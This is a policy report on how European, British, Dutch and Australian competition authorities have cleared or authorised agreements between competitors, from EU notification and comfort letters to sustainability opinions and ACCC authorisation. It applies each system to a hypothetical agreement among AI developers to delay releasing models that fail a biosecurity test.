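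In 1961 the Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body, warned that the paperwork would keep the Commission from examining agreements properly. By 1967 the Commission had accumulated 37,450 cases in four years.

The European Union could not decide notifications quickly. To grant a formal exemption, officials had to investigate, publish a notice inviting comments, consult a committee of the member states and publish the decision. By 1999 they had to publish the notice and the decision in 11 languages. *Support Study for the Evaluation of Regulations 1/2003 and 773/2004* (Steppe, Devroe and colleagues, 2024) counts 642 decisions over the system's roughly 40 years, including procedural decisions and rejected complaints. At that rate, about 16 a year, the 1967 backlog alone would have taken more than 2,300 years to clear.

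### Block exemptions and comfort letters

The Commission responded partly by issuing block exemptions, regulations that exempted whole categories of agreement, such as franchising, exclusive distribution and joint research. A company whose contract fitted one did not have to file it. Eight were in force by 1999, and they greatly reduced the number of filings. They also encouraged companies to write their contracts to fit the permitted clauses, which the Commission called a "straight-jacket effect". Block exemptions work best for agreements that thousands of companies make in similar forms, so they would have been little use for something as unusual as a pact to delay AI models.

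In the early 1970s the Commission's officials began sending comfort letters for agreements that companies still filed. A director in the competition department would write that the agreement either fell outside the prohibition or qualified for an exemption, and the department would close the file. This avoided the committee and most of the translation. By the late 1990s officials were sending 150 to 200 letters a year, and they closed more than 90 per cent of notifications with a letter or by filing them away.

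A comfort letter gave a company much less protection in court than an exemption. In a 1980 case about Lancôme perfumes, the Court of Justice held that such letters did not bind national courts, which could only consider them as one of the facts. A letter saying that an agreement qualified for an exemption could even work against the company, because it implied that the agreement restricted competition, and the national judge had no power to grant the exemption. Business review letters from the US Justice Department have similarly limited force in court, but the Justice Department publishes its letters, while the Commission seldom let outsiders comment before it sent a comfort letter.

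### The arguments over abolition

In the 1999 White Paper, the Commission proposed to end notification. Its main objection was that reading the filings kept it from finding serious cartels, whose members did not file. In more than 35 years, it had prohibited only nine notified agreements that nobody had complained about. Between 1988 and 1998, notifications made up 58 per cent of its new cases, and investigations it started itself made up 13 per cent.

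Some companies also used notification to delay cases against them. A company facing a lawsuit over an agreement could notify the agreement to the Commission, and the national court might then suspend the case until the Commission decided. A national authority lost its jurisdiction once the Commission opened proceedings. The law firm WilmerHale (2002) reported that companies had sometimes filed only to delay a national investigation.

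The EU was also about to grow from 15 members to 25. In the explanatory memorandum for the new regulation, which EU Monitor reproduces, the Commission called prior authorisation by a single body "completely unsustainable" in a union of that size.

The European Commission had considered ways to keep the system. Sharing the power to exempt with national authorities would only have spread the same files over more offices, and faster procedures would have attracted more filings. Another proposal would have exempted any notified agreement unless the Commission objected within six months. Some block exemptions already had this rule for agreements that came close to meeting their terms. The Commission rejected the proposal because it would have given companies even more reason to file, and the Commission did not have the staff to read everything in time. The American shipping regulator works under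 a similar rule but covers only one industry.

The Commission wanted to keep prior approval only for joint production ventures that require large investments, because an authority can't easily undo them later.

The main argument against abolition was that companies would lose legal certainty. A company about to invest in a joint project could no longer get an official decision, and careful lawyers can disagree about whether a benefit is large enough or a restriction indispensable. A company that judged wrongly could be fined and left with a void contract. The Commission answered that decades of cases had made the law fairly predictable and that wider block exemptions would cover most agreements. Abolition would also benefit companies by letting courts enforce a lawful agreement from the day they signed it.

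This answer is convincing for a distribution contract, which a lawyer can compare with hundreds of others, but less so for a new kind of agreement. However, most companies that filed had never received a binding decision, so when the system was abolished they often lost only the chance of a non-binding letter.

Another concern was that authorities and courts in 15 countries might treat the same agreement differently. The Commission replied that national authorities and courts had been applying the prohibition alongside it since 1962 with very few conflicts. It also planned to keep the power to take over a national authority's case, and national courts would have to avoid contradicting its decisions. But these measures protected the Commission's policy more than they protected companies, because the Commission could still prohibit an agreement that a national authority had accepted.

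### The system since 2004

Regulation 1/2003 replaced the old system on 1 May 2004. An agreement that meets the four conditions is now lawful without any decision, and one that restricts competition without meeting them is void from the start. National courts and authorities apply the whole of Article 101, including the exception. Whoever alleges a breach must prove that the agreement restricts competition, and the companies must then prove that it meets the conditions.

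No national authority can give companies a binding answer in advance about whether their agreement is legal. An authority can decide that it has no grounds for action, but according to the European Commission's 2009 report, that decision doesn't bind other authorities or the courts.

The Commission kept one formal way to clear an agreement. Under Article 10 of the Regulation, it can issue a "finding of inapplicability" on its own initiative when the public interest requires, but companies have no right to apply for one. It appears never to have issued one. Steppe and colleagues found 215 decisions on the substance of the competition rules between May 2004 and the end of 2022. Of these, 163 were prohibitions, and in the other 52 the Commission accepted binding promises from the companies. According to an announcement carried by Portugal Global, the total had reached 225 by August 2024, again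 all prohibitions or promises. Companies with a novel question can ask for an informal guidance letter instead.

Competition lawyers would like the Commission to use Article 10. Of the 191 lawyers and in-house counsel who answered a question about it for the support study, 71 per cent thought findings under the article could be effective, and 16 per cent found their value unclear because there were no precedents. Some wanted findings on new subjects such as sustainability, where they thought a lack of guidance was discouraging useful cooperation. Their clients would benefit from more official answers without having to provide the staff to write them.

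The Commission fined cartels more often after the law changed than it had in the 1990s, but the increase began before the change. It fined cartels in 34 decisions in the first five years under the new law, compared with 18 decisions against cartels in the whole of the 1990s, but it had also issued 27 such decisions between January 2000 and April 2004. By then it had already begun to move staff away from notifications, and it was also offering lighter fines to cartel members who confessed. Its open cases fell from 943 in 2000 to 225 in 2007. In 2009 the Commission thought the change had improved enforcement, and called the transition "remarkably smooth".

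Over a longer period, the number of prohibition decisions by the Commission itself hardly changed. Steppe and colleagues counted 121 from 1988 to 2003 and 127 from 2007 to 2022, although the cases may differ in size and difficulty. The bigger difference was at national level, where authorities in the member states and the UK issued 931 under the European rules in the later period. So abolishing notification seems to have helped enforcement mostly by letting more authorities take part.

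The Commission concluded in a September 2024 evaluation, quoted by the law firm Steptoe, that the rules had "performed notably well", but it is now revising them. It consulted the public from July to October 2025 and planned to publish a proposal in the third quarter of 2026, according to MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025). The proposal does not appear to have come out by early December. In *Revision of Regulation 1/2003* (2025), the Commission told member states that its main aims were faster enforcement and better cooperation with national authorities and courts. A return to general notification would work against faster enforcement.

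### Which problems would return with AI developers

A notification system for AI safety agreements would not face the flood of filings that the Commission did. Regulation 17 applied to nearly every industry, and to contracts between manufacturers and their distributors as well as agreements between competitors. Five frontier developers can form only 26 groups of two or more. Even if every group filed a safety agreement, the Commission could have decided them all in less than two years at its old, slow rate. An American agency also would not have to translate anything into 11 languages.

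The Commission's argument that companies no longer needed its help would not apply to delay agreements either. In 1999 the Commission could point to more than 35 years of decisions, but no authority or court has a comparable body of decisions on delay agreements. In that respect AI developers are closer to the companies of 1962, for whom the Commission still thought authorisation had been the right system.

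The practice of filing to delay a lawsuit could easily return if Congress protected developers while their applications were pending. The defendants in a case like *Buist* could file their agreement and ask the judge to wait, and they would be protected for as long as the agency took to decide. Congress could prevent this by giving protection only after a decision, as it does for exporters.

A certification system would also be no better than the European one at finding secret agreements. Developers who had agreed to hold back models just to keep prices up would have no reason to apply, so the Antitrust Division would still need to look for such agreements. If the same few officials had to review applications and run investigations, urgent applications could leave them too little time to investigate, even with only a handful of developers.

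The Commission used comfort letters because it had too many files. An agency with only three files might also use them, because AI models change quickly. If a formal decision took nine months and the developers needed to replace their test within two months, the agency and the developers would both be tempted to settle for a favorable letter with no legal force.

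## How do European authorities clear sustainability agreements today?

Since notification ended, European authorities have found a lighter way to reassure companies, and they use it mostly for agreements meant to help the environment. In a typical sustainability agreement, competitors jointly accept a cost or a limit, such as closing a polluting plant, that would put any one of them at a disadvantage if it acted alone. Customers may pay more or have less choice, while much of the benefit goes to people who aren't customers. An agreement between developers to withhold a dangerous AI model would work in much the same way, and sustainability agreements are the closest European parallel to AI safety agreements.

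### Where companies can ask

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) issued its Green Agreements Guidance in October 2023. The CMA's summary, *Green agreements guidance*, describes an "open-door policy" that lets businesses, trade associations and campaign groups ask the CMA about an agreement before they enter it.

The CMA's *Builders Merchants Federation's supply chain initiative* (2025), an opinion on a scheme for building suppliers, sets out the terms. The CMA works from public information and the applicants' account, which it does not check with customers or competitors. If it has no concerns, it tells the applicants that it does not expect to act against the agreement, and publishes its reasons. It also promises not to fine them if it later finds the agreement illegal, provided they withheld nothing important and keep the agreement under review. If they fail to fix a problem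 that arises later, the CMA can withdraw this protection, but not retroactively.

The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) also gives informal opinions, sometimes in a "no-action letter". It can still investigate afterwards, for example after a complaint, but the companies are safe from fines because they asked first, according to White & Case's *Recent guidance on sustainability cooperation from the Dutch Competition Authority*.

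Germany's Bundeskartellamt decides case by case. In January 2022 it had no objection to a plan by supermarkets to work towards living wages for banana growers. The plan set no common prices. The same month it objected to a dairy industry plan for an agreed surcharge on raw milk, because the plan would have raised prices without making production more sustainable.

The European Commission offers less protection. Under a notice it revised in 2022, companies can ask it for a guidance letter on a novel or unresolved question. The Commission answers if it considers this appropriate and the request fits its enforcement priorities. Its letters are not binding and give no immunity, as Paul Hastings' *Is coordination between competitors sustainable under EU antitrust law* notes.

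### The coal plants

In September 2013, Dutch employers, unions, environmental groups and the government signed a national energy agreement. As part of it, electricity producers planned to close five coal plants from the 1980s, one to six years earlier than they probably would have otherwise. The plants made up about 10 per cent of Dutch generating capacity. The producers' trade association asked ACM whether competition law allowed the plan.

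ACM estimated the effects on Dutch electricity users from 2016 to 2021. In ACM's *Analyse van de Autoriteit Consument en Markt*, the cost side is short: wholesale prices would rise by about 0.9 per cent, which would cost users €75 million a year. On the other side, ACM put a price on each kilogram of pollution that the closures would prevent:

| Pollutant | Reduction per year | Value per kg | Value per year |
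|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | 1.5 million kg | €9.40 | €14.1 million |
| Sulphur dioxide | 2.0 million kg | €5.40 | €10.8 million |
| Fine particles | 0.1 million kg | €44.30 | €4.4 million |

The total comes to about €30 million a year, so users would lose €45 million a year on balance.

The closures would also have cut the plants' carbon dioxide emissions by 4.7 million tonnes a year, but ACM left this out of its calculation. European power producers need a tradable allowance for each tonne they emit, so other companies could have bought the allowances that the closed plants no longer needed and emitted the same amount. Those companies would have saved money on cutting emissions, but the savings would have been spread across Europe, and little would have reached Dutch electricity users. Leaving out the carbon dioxide decided the outcome, because valuing the reduction at only about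 €10 a tonne would have made the benefits equal the costs.

The producers replied that they would invest in offshore wind only if the closures went ahead. Their consultants added that higher electricity prices would save the government €18 million a year in subsidies for renewable energy. ACM did not accept that these benefits followed directly from the closures, and €18 million a year would not have been enough even if they had. It also refused to interpret uncertain forecasts in the producers' favour, because the producers had to prove their case.

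Critics complained that ACM should have judged the energy agreement as a whole and that it had undervalued the benefits. ACM answered in *Private arrangement in Energy Agreement to withdraw production capacity from the market* that it had not done a full social cost-benefit analysis and had no opinion on whether closing the plants was desirable. A government letter published by the Tweede Kamer (2013), the lower house of parliament, pointed out that ACM's view was provisional and did not bind ACM. The organisations behind the energy agreement nevertheless accepted that view and looked for alternatives.

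### Carbon storage and two smaller cases

In June 2022 ACM accepted a joint plan by Shell and TotalEnergies to store carbon dioxide from Dutch industry in empty gas fields under the North Sea. The two companies wanted to sell the first five million tonnes of yearly capacity together, at a joint price, for 15 years. This was about 20 per cent of what the pipeline could carry. They would compete with each other and with other storage companies for the rest.

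Agreeing on a price is normally among the most serious breaches of competition law. But ACM thought that neither company could offer a reliable service alone, because the technology was untested and customers needed to know that the service would not be interrupted. Customers would gain a new way to deal with their emissions, and their option to buy allowances instead would limit what the two companies could charge. ACM's *Shell and TotalEnergies can collaborate in the storage of CO2* concludes that the benefits to customers and society exceeded the harm to competition. ACM added that the benefits to society would probably have justified the plan even if customers had been worse off. It did not need this argument to reach its conclusion, so the case is weak evidence that such an argument would succeed.

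The oil companies were creating something new to sell, whereas the power producers wanted to withdraw something they already sold. The 60-day agreement between A, B and C looks more like the power producers' agreement on coal plants.

ACM has accepted agreements to stop offering things that customers hardly cared about. For example, Coca-Cola, another drinks company and two supermarket chains agreed to drop the plastic handles on multipacks. Market research indicated that the handles played no part in competition, and each company could choose when to drop them.

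Dutch garden centres also got approval for a temporary joint boycott of growers who use illegal pesticides. ACM reasoned that competition law does not protect an advantage that growers gain by breaking the law. If a statute set safety limits for AI models, companies might use the same reasoning to defend a joint refusal to deal with developers who ignored those limits.

### How rough can the numbers be?

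The CMA used much rougher estimates for the builders' merchants. Their federation, with about 1,000 members, wanted to recommend that the whole industry use one company, Verisio, to assess suppliers' environmental records. Rival assessors could lose business, and Verisio might then raise its prices.

To value the climate benefit, the CMA assumed that the scheme would bring the industry's emission cuts forward by one month. That would save 60,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases a year by 2030, at a net benefit of about £200 a tonne, or very roughly £10 million. The CMA also tried a pessimistic case, with a 50 per cent price rise and much smaller emission benefits, and still found a small gain. But it had no evidence that the scheme would bring the cuts forward by a month.

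The federation also agreed to hold a competition for its recommendation within 24 months and to let merchants move their data to another assessor. The CMA could not tell from a light review whether Verisio needed the full 24 months, so it told the federation to shorten the period if possible. An authority that reviewed the 60-day agreement this lightly might also be unable to tell whether the full 60 days were needed.

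The Commission issued its first letters under the revised notice in July 2025, covering two plans. Car makers wanted to negotiate patent licences together, and port operators led by Maersk's APM Terminals wanted to buy electric container-handling equipment jointly. The port operators accepted a cap to protect equipment suppliers and agreed to exchange only the commercial information they needed, according to CDE Almería's *Commission issues guidance on sustainability deal to cut CO₂ emissions*. The Commission answered the port operators about seven months after they asked. The builders' merchants had waited more than 13 months from their first request, partly because they revised it.

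### Whose benefits count?

To qualify for an exemption, an agreement must give consumers a fair share of its benefits. European authorities disagree about who those consumers are.

The Commission treats the customers of the product concerned as the consumers who must receive a fair share of an agreement's benefits. Benefits in a related market can also count if substantially the same people receive them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *CMA publishes its draft environmental sustainability guidance* (2023) explains that the CMA generally adopted the same approach. If drivers pay more for cleaner fuel, cleaner air in their own city could therefore count, but cleaner air in a country they never visit could not.

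This rule stops companies from making one group pay for another group's benefit, which is normally a decision for an elected government. The counterargument is that buyers of a polluting product have been getting it cheaply because others bear part of the cost. If so, the buyers have a weak claim to full compensation when the price goes up.

ACM's 2021 draft guidelines would have counted benefits to society as a whole in some environmental cases. The Commission was not persuaded, and ACM toned down its approach in the final rules of October 2023, according to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Sustainability and Competition*. ACM kept some flexibility by promising not to enforce the law in two additional situations.

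The CMA counts the benefits to everyone in the UK only when an agreement helps to combat climate change. It makes this exception because of the "exceptional nature of the harms posed by climate change", Slaughter and May report. For any other agreement, the companies must show that the people who buy the product receive enough in return. Travers Smith note that a benefit to the country or the world "in the abstract" is not enough.

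### The 60-day agreement in Europe

A, B and C might not get an opinion from the national authorities. The CMA's open-door policy covers environmental agreements. *Shell-Total CO2 storage plan fleshes out European antitrust debate on sustainability* (Hirst, 2022) reported that ACM commented on the carbon storage plan only because of its environmental side. The Commission takes novel questions on other subjects. But judging by the headline of a Law360 report, its competition chief argued in September 2026 that competition in AI reduces risk, which is discouraging for companies that want to limit that competition.

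If an authority did review the agreement, the result could depend on whose benefits it counted. In the earlier example, which counted the benefit to everyone, the delay had to lower the probability of an attack by more than one in 1,000 to be worthwhile. B's 20 million subscribers make up about 6 per cent of a population of 340 million and would suffer about 6 per cent of the damage. If the authority counted only the benefit to them, the delay would have to lower the probability by about one in 60, which is much less plausible for a two-month pause.

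The developers could argue that the delay affects everyone who uses AI, not only B's subscribers. In a country where most adults use AI, the customers and the public are nearly the same people, so the narrow rule would lead to almost the same result as the broad one. This argument gets stronger as more people use AI. But the developers would still have to prove how much the delay lowers the risk.

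They could also ask the CMA to treat a biological attack as exceptional, as it does climate change. However, the government has legally binding carbon targets and official values for a tonne of carbon dioxide, which the CMA used for the builders' merchants, but no official value for a small reduction in the risk of an attack.

Another difficulty arises if a fourth developer, D, keeps selling an equally dangerous model, because an attacker can use that one instead. B's customers would then wait two months for nothing, much as Dutch electricity users in the coal case would have paid for a cut in carbon dioxide emissions that emissions elsewhere would have offset.

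In its summary of the guidance, the CMA says that agreements to phase out unsustainable products are unlikely to raise concerns, but that agreements to limit innovation or fix prices are very likely to be unlawful. A delay agreement resembles both a phase-out and a limit on innovation.

An authority might therefore clear only the easier parts. In January 2026 the CMA did this for LENs, a scheme through which companies jointly pay farmers to restore land. It accepted the scheme's general framework, with conditions, but left companies to judge for themselves whether their individual deals were legal. A similar answer for A, B and C would not cover the clause that makes B wait.

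### What a favourable opinion leaves open

Customers can still sue, because the CMA's promise covers fines and the disqualification of directors but not private claims, according to JD Supra's *Environmental sustainability agreements*. European courts generally award actual losses, so if B's subscribers had the same losses, they could claim up to $100 million, rather than the $300 million possible in the United States.

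One authority's opinion also does not bind another. The CMA cannot make commitments for the Commission, and the Commission's letter to the port operators applies for five years and only within the European Economic Area.

Facts can also change after the authority has answered. Shell and TotalEnergies later decided not to invest in the pipeline, and the Dutch government committed €639 million to keep the project going, according to Offshore Engineer's *Netherlands Commits $726M for Aramis CCS as Shell, TotalEnergies Opt Out*. The two companies still planned to develop storage, but ACM had assessed a plan in which they would also help build the pipeline. AI developers would face the same problem each time they replaced their test.

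### Has anyone wanted this?

By January 2026 the CMA had published only four opinions, according to Macfarlanes' *Narrowing the LENs*. ACM lists about 11 initiatives that it assessed between October 2023 and July 2026, on subjects from coffee capsules to pallets for bricks. The Commission seems to have received no sustainability plans for almost three years after it revised its notice, as De Brauw (2025) observed. Only one of its two letters in 2025 was mainly about the environment.

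In October 2022 Olivier Guersent, then head of the Commission's competition department, suggested that competition law might not be much of an obstacle, because no company had accepted the offer to discuss such an agreement. At about the same time, ACM's chairman, Martijn Snoep, argued that companies were not cooperating because they feared breaking the law, and that informal guidance was crucial.

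The low numbers may mean that companies don't need the opinions, or that they don't think a non-binding opinion is worth months of work. Macfarlanes called the LENs opinion a missed opportunity because it gave the businesses less reassurance than they needed. Companies with a doubtful plan also have a good reason not to ask, since the Dutch power producers asked for an opinion and then had to drop their agreement.

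## How does Australia authorise otherwise unlawful agreements?

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) can authorise an agreement that would otherwise be an illegal cartel if it finds that the benefit to the public outweighs the harm. The benefit need not relate to competition or go to the companies' own customers. While the authorisation is in force, neither the government nor a customer can win a case over the agreement under the competition rules that the authorisation lists. This gives companies much more protection than a favourable opinion from a European authority, which leaves customers free to sue.

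### From application to decision

The ACCC doesn't advise companies on whether a plan would break the law, though its staff will discuss the process and read a draft application. One company or a trade association can apply for everyone involved. The fee is A$7,500, or A$2,500 to replace an existing authorisation. The ACCC's application form (2017) requires a signed declaration and a public version of the application detailed enough for outsiders to comment on. Applicants can ask to keep parts confidential but must justify each request.

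The ACCC puts the application on a public register and usually invites comments from customers, competitors and government departments. It then publishes a draft decision with its reasons and takes a second round of comments. Anyone interested can ask for a conference, where all sides speak directly to a commissioner.

The draft gives applicants a chance to strengthen a weak case. In 2023–24 the ACCC proposed to reject an application from Australia's energy market operator, which wanted to coordinate with energy companies on the timing of work on the system. The operator then supplied more evidence of the benefits, and the ACCC authorised the plan with conditions (ACCC and AER 2024).

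The ACCC has six months to decide. If it misses the deadline, the application counts as granted, according to Australian Competition Law's *Competition and Consumer Act 2010 (Cth) Section 90*. It can extend the deadline by up to six months only if it has prepared a draft decision and the applicant agrees. An applicant facing a draft refusal has good reason to agree, since the alternative is probably a final refusal. Holding a conference also temporarily pauses the six-month period. The deadline does not apply to applications to replace an existing authorisation.

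Protection usually starts 21 days after the final decision. During that time, the applicants or others with a sufficient interest can ask the Australian Competition Tribunal to rehear the matter under section 101 of the *Competition and Consumer Act 2010* (Cth). A request delays the start of protection, so an opponent can hold up an agreement that the ACCC has approved.

### What the companies are safe from

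Under section 88 of the *Competition and Consumer Act 2010* (Cth), the prohibitions listed in an authorisation "do not apply" to the authorised conduct. A private plaintiff therefore has no breach to sue over, whereas an American export certificate still allows claims for actual damages. This protection is valuable because cartel penalties can be large. In 2023 the Federal Court ordered BlueScope Steel to pay A$57.5 million for attempted price-fixing, the largest cartel penalty in Australia up to then.

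An authorisation can cover companies that join later. If the ACCC had provided for this, a fourth AI developer could sign the 60-day agreement without a new application. But any company that breaks a condition loses the protection.

The ACCC cannot authorise anything companies did before its decision, although it can grant interim protection while it considers an application. The defendants in a case like *Buist* could apply for permission to cooperate in future, but they would remain liable for what they had already done. This removes much of the reason for filing late, which was a problem under the old European system.

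### What counts as a benefit?

The legal test depends on the type of conduct. Some agreements are illegal only if they substantially reduce competition. The ACCC can authorise these if they would not have that effect, or if their public benefit would outweigh the public detriment. It can authorise cartels and other conduct that the law prohibits outright only on the second ground. Australia's cartel rules cover restrictions on output, so A, B and C would almost certainly have to show a net public benefit.

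The Act does not define benefit or detriment. In a 1976 decision that the ACCC still follows, the Tribunal described a public benefit as "anything of value to the community generally". The Tribunal later defined detriment about as broadly. An engineer in Australia could therefore argue that a ban on competitive bidding saves lives, and the ACCC would have to consider whether that was true.

The ACCC regularly weighs benefits of this kind. About a third of the applications it decided in 2024 included claims of environmental benefit, according to *ACCC releases final guide on sustainability collaborations*. Gilbert + Tobin's *ACCC consults draft guidance sustainability collaborations* quotes the ACCC's acting chair, Mick Keogh, as saying that the agency has a "clear legal mandate" to take sustainability into account.

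The test is so broad that applicants can be unsure which benefits count. *Defining 'public benefit'* argued in 2007 that the ACCC's main guide was badly out of date and that a newer summary did not explain which benefits the ACCC might consider. The ACCC's *Guidelines for Authorisation of Conduct (non-merger)* (2017) partly addressed this, with sections on benefits, detriments and how to quantify them. Applicants have to persuade the ACCC that their agreement meets the test. The ACCC compares what is likely to happen with and without the agreement, so a benefit that would happen anyway doesn't count.

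### Bars that agreed not to sell cheap drinks

Queensland's liquor regulator wrote a model agreement for bars that wanted to reduce drunken violence. Bars that adopt it can agree not to offer extreme discounts, cards for several free drinks or drinking games, and not to promote very strong drinks such as overproof rum. The ACCC had authorised these terms since 2010, and in November 2019 the liquor regulator asked it to authorise them for another five years.

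A bar can stop discounting on its own, but the ACCC's *Determination* (2020) explains that it is less likely to do so if its customers can go to a competitor. A has the same problem with B. The ACCC expected the agreements to reduce violence, road accidents and the burden on hospitals and police. It weighed these benefits against higher prices, including for moderate drinkers, less choice and weaker competition between bars. The ACCC also recognised that limits on discounts could raise the bars' profits, and that where customers had few other places to go, bars might agree to the limits whether or not they reduced harm.

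There was little evidence of a benefit. Bars in Townsville and the Whitsundays had each tried minimum prices for six months. In Townsville the data on complaints were inconclusive, although the police and other observers were positive. In the Whitsundays nothing seemed to improve. Both groups abandoned minimum prices, and by 2020 none of the state's 70 active agreements used the limits on prices or supply.

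The ACCC nevertheless found that a significant benefit was likely, relying largely on the general link between alcohol consumption and harm. It took the two abandoned trials as a sign that its conditions worked, because bars could use the limits only if the liquor regulator found them appropriate and proportionate to a specific harm. This was a generous interpretation, since both trials had failed. Still, the stakes were low, and the authorisation did not let bars fix the actual price of a drink.

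The ACCC decided in April 2020, five months after the application, and the authorisation ran until 30 April 2025. Only three outside groups commented before its draft decision, and none objected. Elsewhere in Australia, New South Wales, Victoria, South Australia, Western Australia and the Northern Territory had exempted such agreements by statute, so they did not need individual approval.

Many of the people who would benefit were not drinkers. The ACCC only had to compare the total benefit with the total harm, whereas under the European Commission's approach the bars would have had to show that the customers who paid more got a fair share of the benefit.

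### Infant formula

The ACCC was less sure about an agreement between infant formula manufacturers and importers not to advertise formula for babies up to 12 months old. The agreement was part of Australia's response to a World Health Organization code on breast-milk substitutes. The ACCC renewed the authorisation for three years in 2021, but called the decision "finely balanced". The companies could still advertise toddler milk, possibly as a way of promoting infant formula, according to Food Processing's *ACCC recommits to infant formula marketing restrictions*.

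On 25 March 2024, the industry asked the ACCC to authorise the agreement for five more years. The ACCC heard from Nestlé, Danone, midwives, doctors, breastfeeding groups, academics and a church. In September it proposed to refuse the application. Keogh said in the ACCC's (2024) announcement that problems with the agreement's effectiveness left too little evidence of a net public benefit. After a conference in October, the ACCC refused the application on 6 February 2025, more than ten months after it was made.

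The ACCC's main objection was that the agreement did too little good. Supermarket News' *ACCC Denies Industry Code On Marketing Infant Formula* reports that it was voluntary and narrow, and did not cover the full range of digital marketing. The agreement ended on 28 February, according to the MAIF Agreement Complaints Committee (2025). The government plans mandatory controls, but the health department estimated in October 2024 that these would take two years. Refusing to authorise a weak agreement can therefore leave a gap before mandatory controls begin. New Zealand's Commerce Commission authorised similar restrictions after concluding that the benefits probably outweighed the loss of competition, according to Scoop.

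### Routes for routine agreements

Companies can use a simpler procedure, notification, for a few kinds of conduct. They file a notice and are protected unless the ACCC objects, either at first or later. The ACCC's *Small business collective bargaining* describes this procedure for farmers and other small businesses that want to negotiate as a group with a large customer or supplier. The procedure was not designed for large competitors that want to withhold a product.

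Since 2017 the ACCC has also been able to create class exemptions, which protect a category of conduct without reviewing each agreement, as Australian Competition Law's *Authorisation and notification* explains. One exemption covers collective bargaining by small businesses. The ACCC could in principle create another for common AI safety tests and warnings about new vulnerabilities, and require individual approval only for agreements to delay. But it would need to know enough about such agreements to describe the harmless ones in advance.

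### Delay, refusals and cost

Companies in Australia have less incentive to apply for authorisation than companies in Europe had for notifying their agreements before 2004. Applying does not by itself protect an Australian company from penalties, and the company has to explain its plans in public.

Even so, the ACCC has struggled to keep to its own timetable. It aims to publish 80 per cent of draft decisions within four months:

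| Year | Drafts within four months |
|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 72% |
| 2021–22 | 95% |
| 2022–23 | 71% |
| 2023–24 | 46% |

The text of the annual report gives the last figure as 50 per cent. The ACCC and AER blame the delays on complicated cases and on applicants who sent information late or changed their plans. Some of the slow cases also had no statutory deadline because they were applications to replace existing authorisations.

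The ACCC sometimes refuses applications outright. In 2023–24 it turned down Bakers Delight, a bakery chain that wanted to set tiers of prices for promotional products, because its franchisees would have had less freedom to make their own decisions. The public register shows the outcome of every application, but a refusal rate calculated from it would understate how often the ACCC rejects part of a plan. For example, when makers of diesel exhaust fluid asked to keep cooperating to secure a scarce ingredient, the ACCC thought their request too broad and approved a narrower version under government oversight.

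For companies the size of frontier developers, the fee is trivial. Preparing the evidence would cost far more, and the publicity might also hurt them far more than the fee. The more serious objection is that applicants know more than the ACCC about their own industry and choose what to tell it. The ACCC can ask anyone for specific information, and critics can correct the application through public comments. Public comments work well if the critics are informed, as they were about infant formula. They worked less well for the bars, because nobody wrote in to argue against the application.

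### What A, B and C would have to show

An Australian authorisation would do nothing about the $300 million claim in the United States, but the three developers could need one to carry out the 60-day agreement in Australia. Besides the agreement and the auditor's contract, they would have to file evidence on several questions:

- how much a model that fails the test would actually help someone make a biological weapon
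- how long it takes to add safeguards, and whether a limited release would be enough
- what each developer would do without the agreement
- how many customers would have to wait, and what other models they could use
- whether other developers offer equally dangerous models.

What the developers would do without the agreement could matter most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an attack during the 60 days is 2.5 in 1,000 if only A withholds its model and 0.5 in 1,000 if all three developers wait. The agreement lowers the chance by 2 in 1,000. If an attack would do $100 billion of damage, that reduction is worth $200 million, twice the $100 million that B's customers lose. The ACCC would not count any safety gained from A's own decision as a benefit of the agreement, because A would have withheld its model anyway.

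Now suppose D, which has not signed the agreement, sells a comparable model. If the agreement then lowers the chance of an attack by only 0.5 in 1,000, the benefit falls to $50 million and the developers' application for authorisation should fail. This is close to what happened with infant formula, where the agreement covered too little.

Nobody could measure such probabilities with much confidence. The ACCC does not always require numbers, and it approved the bars' agreement without reliable ones. It would probably want more evidence before letting three of the largest AI companies withhold their best products. A published test result from an independent laboratory would help, but the developers would need to keep the details of a biological weapons test confidential while telling the public enough to judge the agreement.

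D could object that the agreement protects the leaders, and start-ups that build on B's model could describe what two months' delay would cost them. Biosecurity researchers could criticise or defend the test. If the ACCC approved the agreement, D could also ask the Tribunal to review the decision. B's Australian subscribers would have to make their case at this stage too, because once the protection took effect they could not claim for the delay under the listed rules, even if it later proved unnecessary.

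## How fast can competitor agreements be cleared in an emergency?

Australia's ordinary authorisation can take six months, but in March 2020 the ACCC let supermarkets start cooperating three days after they applied. Authorities elsewhere were nearly as quick in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic:

| Clearance | Start | Protection or answer | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital medicines, EU | 6 April | 8 April | 2 |
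| Supermarkets, Australia | 20 March | 23 March | 3 |
| Medical distributors, US | 30 March | 4 April | 5 |
| Groceries, UK | 19 March | 28 March | 9 |

The British time is measured from a government announcement, and the others from a request. Most of these agreements would help scarce goods reach people, whereas a delay agreement between AI developers would hold a product back, so the pandemic is better evidence of how fast an authority can act than of whether it would approve a delay agreement.

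### Seven days in Washington

In March 2020 the Department of Justice's Antitrust Division and the FTC said they would aim to answer requests for business review letters and advisory opinions on public health and safety within seven calendar days of receiving all the necessary information. Under the *Joint Antitrust Statement Regarding COVID-19*, companies could apply to the Division by email. They had to explain the link to the pandemic, name the participants and main customers, send any contracts, and state the plan's duration and geographic area. Officials could take further details orally. Each answer was valid for one year, and companies could ask for another.

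The first request came from McKesson and four other large distributors of medical supplies. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and the health department had asked them to help find masks, gowns and medicines abroad and send them where hospitals needed them most. The government was also organising flights to bring in supplies faster than ships could. The Department of Justice wrote in *Business Review Request Pursuant to COVID-19 Expedited Procedure* (2020) that it did not intend to challenge the distributors' work.

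The distributors promised not to use the collaboration to raise prices or reduce output, and to end it once the disruption was over. They also promised to make all reasonable efforts to give sensitive information only to the agency that asked for it, not to one another. They could talk without an official on the call when necessary, but the same terms applied.

Some of the work had already begun. The Division normally considers only proposed conduct, but it made an exception because of the national emergency. It also relied on court decisions that protect private companies when an agreement with a federal agency, or a clear federal policy, compels their conduct and the agency supervises it. AI developers might make the same argument if a federal agency signed an agreement with each of them requiring a delay, and then supervised the delay. The argument would defeat a claim by B's subscribers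 only if a court accepted it.

The Justice Department said it had completed in days a review that ordinarily takes many months, according to Law360's *DOJ OKs Medical Supply Partnership For COVID-19 Response*. AmerisourceBergen, a medicine distributor, also got its letter within the seven-day target, which the head of the Antitrust Division called "ambitious" in Law360's *DOJ Won't Challenge Medicine Distributor During Crisis*.

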